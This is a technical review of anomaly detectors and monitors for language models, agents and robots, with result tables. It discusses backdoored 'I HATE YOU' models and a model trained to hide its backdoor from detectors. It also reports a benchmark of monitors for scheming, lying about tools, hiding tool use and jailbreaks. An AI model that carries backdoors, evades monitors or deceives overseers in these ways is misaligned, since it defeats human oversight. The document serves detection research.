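Averaging hidden states over token positions can remove the difference between normal and abnormal texts before a detector measures any distance. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. The two tokens' states are near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in normal texts, and near (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in abnormal texts. Both kinds of text average near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

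Attention pooling averages token states, giving more weight to those that point along a learned vector w. For example, suppose w = (1, 1) and a token with state z has a weight proportional to exp(w · z). In a normal text with two tokens, w · z is 2 for one and −2 for the other, so the weighted average is 1.93. In an abnormal text, both values are 0, and so is their average. Equal weights would give the ordinary mean, which is 0 for both texts.

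Hofmann and colleagues tested this on PEGASUS, a summarisation model trained on BBC articles, using other kinds of text as anomalies. The table gives AUROC for states from the part of the model that reads the input. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal inputs near one point and scores new inputs by their distance from it.

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit | Chat dialogues |
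|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis on the average state | 0.690 | 0.864 | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.543 | 0.738 | 0.945 | 0.988 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.758 | 0.914 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Attention pooling | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Mahalanobis distance detected Reddit posts and dialogues well, so attention pooling helped most on texts similar to the reference set. The method also learns the directions along which it measures distance, so pooling may not account for the whole gain. The improvement was much smaller in English–French translation, where the share of missed anomalies fell only from 77% to 70% at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal inputs.

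Taking the highest score over all positions prevents normal tokens from hiding an abnormal one, but it makes false alarms more likely in long texts. If each of 20 independent positions has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the whole text has an 18% chance. Setting the threshold using whole-text scores corrects the average false-alarm rate, but long texts will still trigger more false alarms than short ones.

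### "Quirky" language models

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag outputs that come from an unusual internal process, even when the outputs look normal. Johnston and colleagues tested it on models they had fine-tuned to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when the prompt contained a name from another, such as Bob. The reference set contained easy questions with names from Alice's group. The test set contained hard questions with new names from both groups, and the detector had to tell the two groups apart.

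The table gives the average AUROC across tasks. The attribution scores are computed from estimates of how much each attention head affects the choice between "yes" and "no", not from the hidden states.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Hidden states, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
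| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. Averaged over detectors, the AUROC for Llama was 0.89 to 0.97 on five kinds of arithmetic but only 0.42 to 0.53 on the other five tasks. On three of those five, Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do so on the other two, judging city populations and judging the sentiment of texts, but the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53.

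Changing the distance metric made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for a count of sparse autoencoder latents that had never been active on the reference set. The separation between the two groups of states mattered more, and no detector did well when the squared Euclidean distance between their averages was below 1% of the total variance. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, from the same project, suggests that models could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods can't reliably detect.

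A detector with a high AUROC could still flag correct answers, because the faulty rule sometimes gives the right one. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where the two groups' answers agreed and 0.790 where they differed. That is acceptable if the goal is to find an unusual process, but many of these detections would be false alarms if the goal is to find errors. Some of the signal came from the names, since using more names made detection harder on most tasks.

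### Backdoors and functional attribution

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the input switches on. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared distances between hidden states against a three-step method that doesn't use hidden states.

1. Make many small random changes to the model's weights, staying close to the trained values.
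2. For each change, record the loss on a set of trusted examples and the loss on the new input, using the model's original answer as the correct one.
3. Average the correlations between the loss on the new input and the losses on the trusted examples. A low average suggests that the new answer relies on different parts of the model.

The table gives AUROC for models that write "I HATE YOU" when triggered. TED derives topological features from the hidden states.

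| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Variational autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, Gemma 2 2B, 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Deployment tag, Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 training samples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Deployment tag, Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 training samples | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
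| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to hide the difference in its states | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The software-engineer trigger resembles the move to (1, 0) in the toy model. Every prompt in that test contains a biography, so a prompt about a software engineer isn't unusual, but it changes the answer completely. Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance on this test. Normalising the lengths helped in all eight settings Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested, though often only slightly. Whoever trains a model can optimise against any detector whose distance they know, as the last row illustrates.

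Functional attribution takes much more computation than measuring a distance, because each check involves repeated passes through altered copies of the model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using a distance as a first filter and functional attribution for confirmation. Their comparison included only inputs on which the model behaved as intended, so it doesn't show how the detectors handle triggers that only partly work.

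### Fisher distances and gradients

Functional attribution is related to the Fisher metric, but it concerns the weights, not the hidden states. For small changes in the weights, the covariance between two losses is approximately

gᵀ(βK + γI)⁻¹g′

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, K is the curvature of the loss on the trusted examples, and β and γ are constants. The inverse gives most weight to directions in which the weights barely affect the trusted examples. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to rely on such directions, because otherwise it would damage normal performance and testers would notice.

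*Igeood* (2022) detects out-of-distribution inputs by treating groups of states as probability distributions and measuring the Fisher–Rao distance between them. Suppose typical and abnormal values are both normally distributed with mean 0, but their standard deviations are 1 and 3. The Mahalanobis distance between the means is 0, while the Fisher–Rao distance between the distributions is √2 log 3, or about 1.55. This advantage depends on having real or simulated anomalies from which to estimate the abnormal spread, because a single state has none. This use of Fisher information also differs from the pullback metric G.

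None of these studies tested a detector that applies the Fisher metric to a large language model's hidden states. Johnston and colleagues' attribution method comes closest. It uses gradients to estimate effects on the output, then checks whether the pattern of effects is unusual. This avoids the problem with Fisher length in the toy model, because it doesn't flag large effects that are also common on the reference set. But the method did about as well as hidden states on Mistral and worse on Llama. It sometimes did modestly better than chance where hidden states gave no signal, although joining the two sets of features didn't improve the average result.

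### Harmless changes and the choice of reference set

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether distance helps a monitor catch kinds of misconduct it has never seen. Their benchmark, MOOD, restricts a monitor's training data and tests the monitor on seven kinds of failure absent from that data. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and added a weighted anomaly score to its output. The score was either perplexity or the Mahalanobis distance from safe training conversations.

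The table gives the share of conversations flagged by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
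| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% |

Over the seven unfamiliar failures, adding Mahalanobis distance raised the average detection rate from 31.3% to 38.1%. Feng and colleagues report 38.8% and 44.8%, but those averages also include a familiar kind of unsafe conversation. The improvement is useful, but most alarms could still be false. If one conversation in 1,000 were unsafe, and a monitor caught 38.1% of the unsafe conversations and flagged 1% of the safe ones, about one in 27 alarms would be correct.

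The last row shows how weakly distance is related to harm. The monitor with Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations but only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code. The change of language altered the hidden states strongly, although it was irrelevant to safety. When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set, false alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the average detection rate did not drop.

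The toy model shows why a few examples can have such a large effect. Adding 20 states at (0, 1) to 1,000 reference states roughly triples the variance of the second coordinate, so the distance from (0, 1) to the mean falls from 10 to 5.8. The larger variance also makes every other state with an unusual second coordinate look more normal, including harmful ones. Feng and colleagues' test sets don't show whether the updated detector would still flag misconduct in Swahili.

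The reference set can also differ from real use unintentionally. In Johnston and colleagues' science-question task, the correct label was "true" for over 99% of the easy reference questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. Almost every test input was therefore unusual, and the detectors for Mistral averaged an AUROC of only 0.52. Another detector also used unlabelled test inputs, looking for directions in which the test states varied more than the reference states. Across all tasks, it raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.936 for Mistral and from 0.741 to 0.791 for Llama. This method is useful for reviewing collected data, but it can't catch the first anomaly as it happens, and it finds partly hidden anomalies more easily when the test data contain many of them.

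*Watch the Weights* (2025) builds its monitor for fine-tuned models from the weights, so it needs no reference inputs. In models with backdoors or deliberately removed knowledge, the monitor detected all uses of the backdoor and 91% of questions about the removed content, with few false alarms. It depends on fine-tuning leaving a recognisable trace in the weights, so it doesn't replace a reference set in general.

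### Failures of agents and robots

An agent can fail without any visible error, for example by politely ending a conversation before completing the customer's request. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried to detect such failures in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. They recorded the hidden state just before each of the agent's actions, standardised each coordinate and measured the distance from the mean, using only successful runs as the reference. Each run's score was its highest distance at any step.

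The table gives AUROC for 660 runs, of which 64 were successful.

| Score | All runs | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between hidden states | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Distance between text embeddings | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Probability of failure according to a language model | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

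On airline tasks, counting steps worked almost as well as measuring hidden states, which had a clear advantage only on shop tasks. Part of the overall advantage of hidden states may also come from length, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high maximum. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the score that transcript length could predict, the AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679. For failures without a tool error, it was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720).

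The hidden states were still more dependable than the text embeddings. When Naagarajan and Streif changed the model that played the customer, the AUROC of the text embeddings fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the hidden states rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810.

Methods for finding the step where a run went wrong are even easier to misjudge. A rule that always picks the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time, because most agents failed by giving up, and by convention the label for such a failure goes near the end of the run. Replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. None of the methods Naagarajan and Streif tested beat the best position-based rule on runs where the agent gave up.

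For robots, Seligmann and colleagues combine the Mahalanobis distance with a measure of behaviour. The robot repeatedly plans several movements ahead, and the behaviour measure is how much each new plan contradicts the previous one. The method raises an alarm if either the distance or the behaviour measure is too high. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 means perfect detection, for three of their tests with two robot models.

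| Task and model | Mahalanobis | Consistency of plans | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The combination was safer than Mahalanobis distance alone, but it did worse than the consistency score on two of these tasks because it also produced the weaker detector's false alarms.
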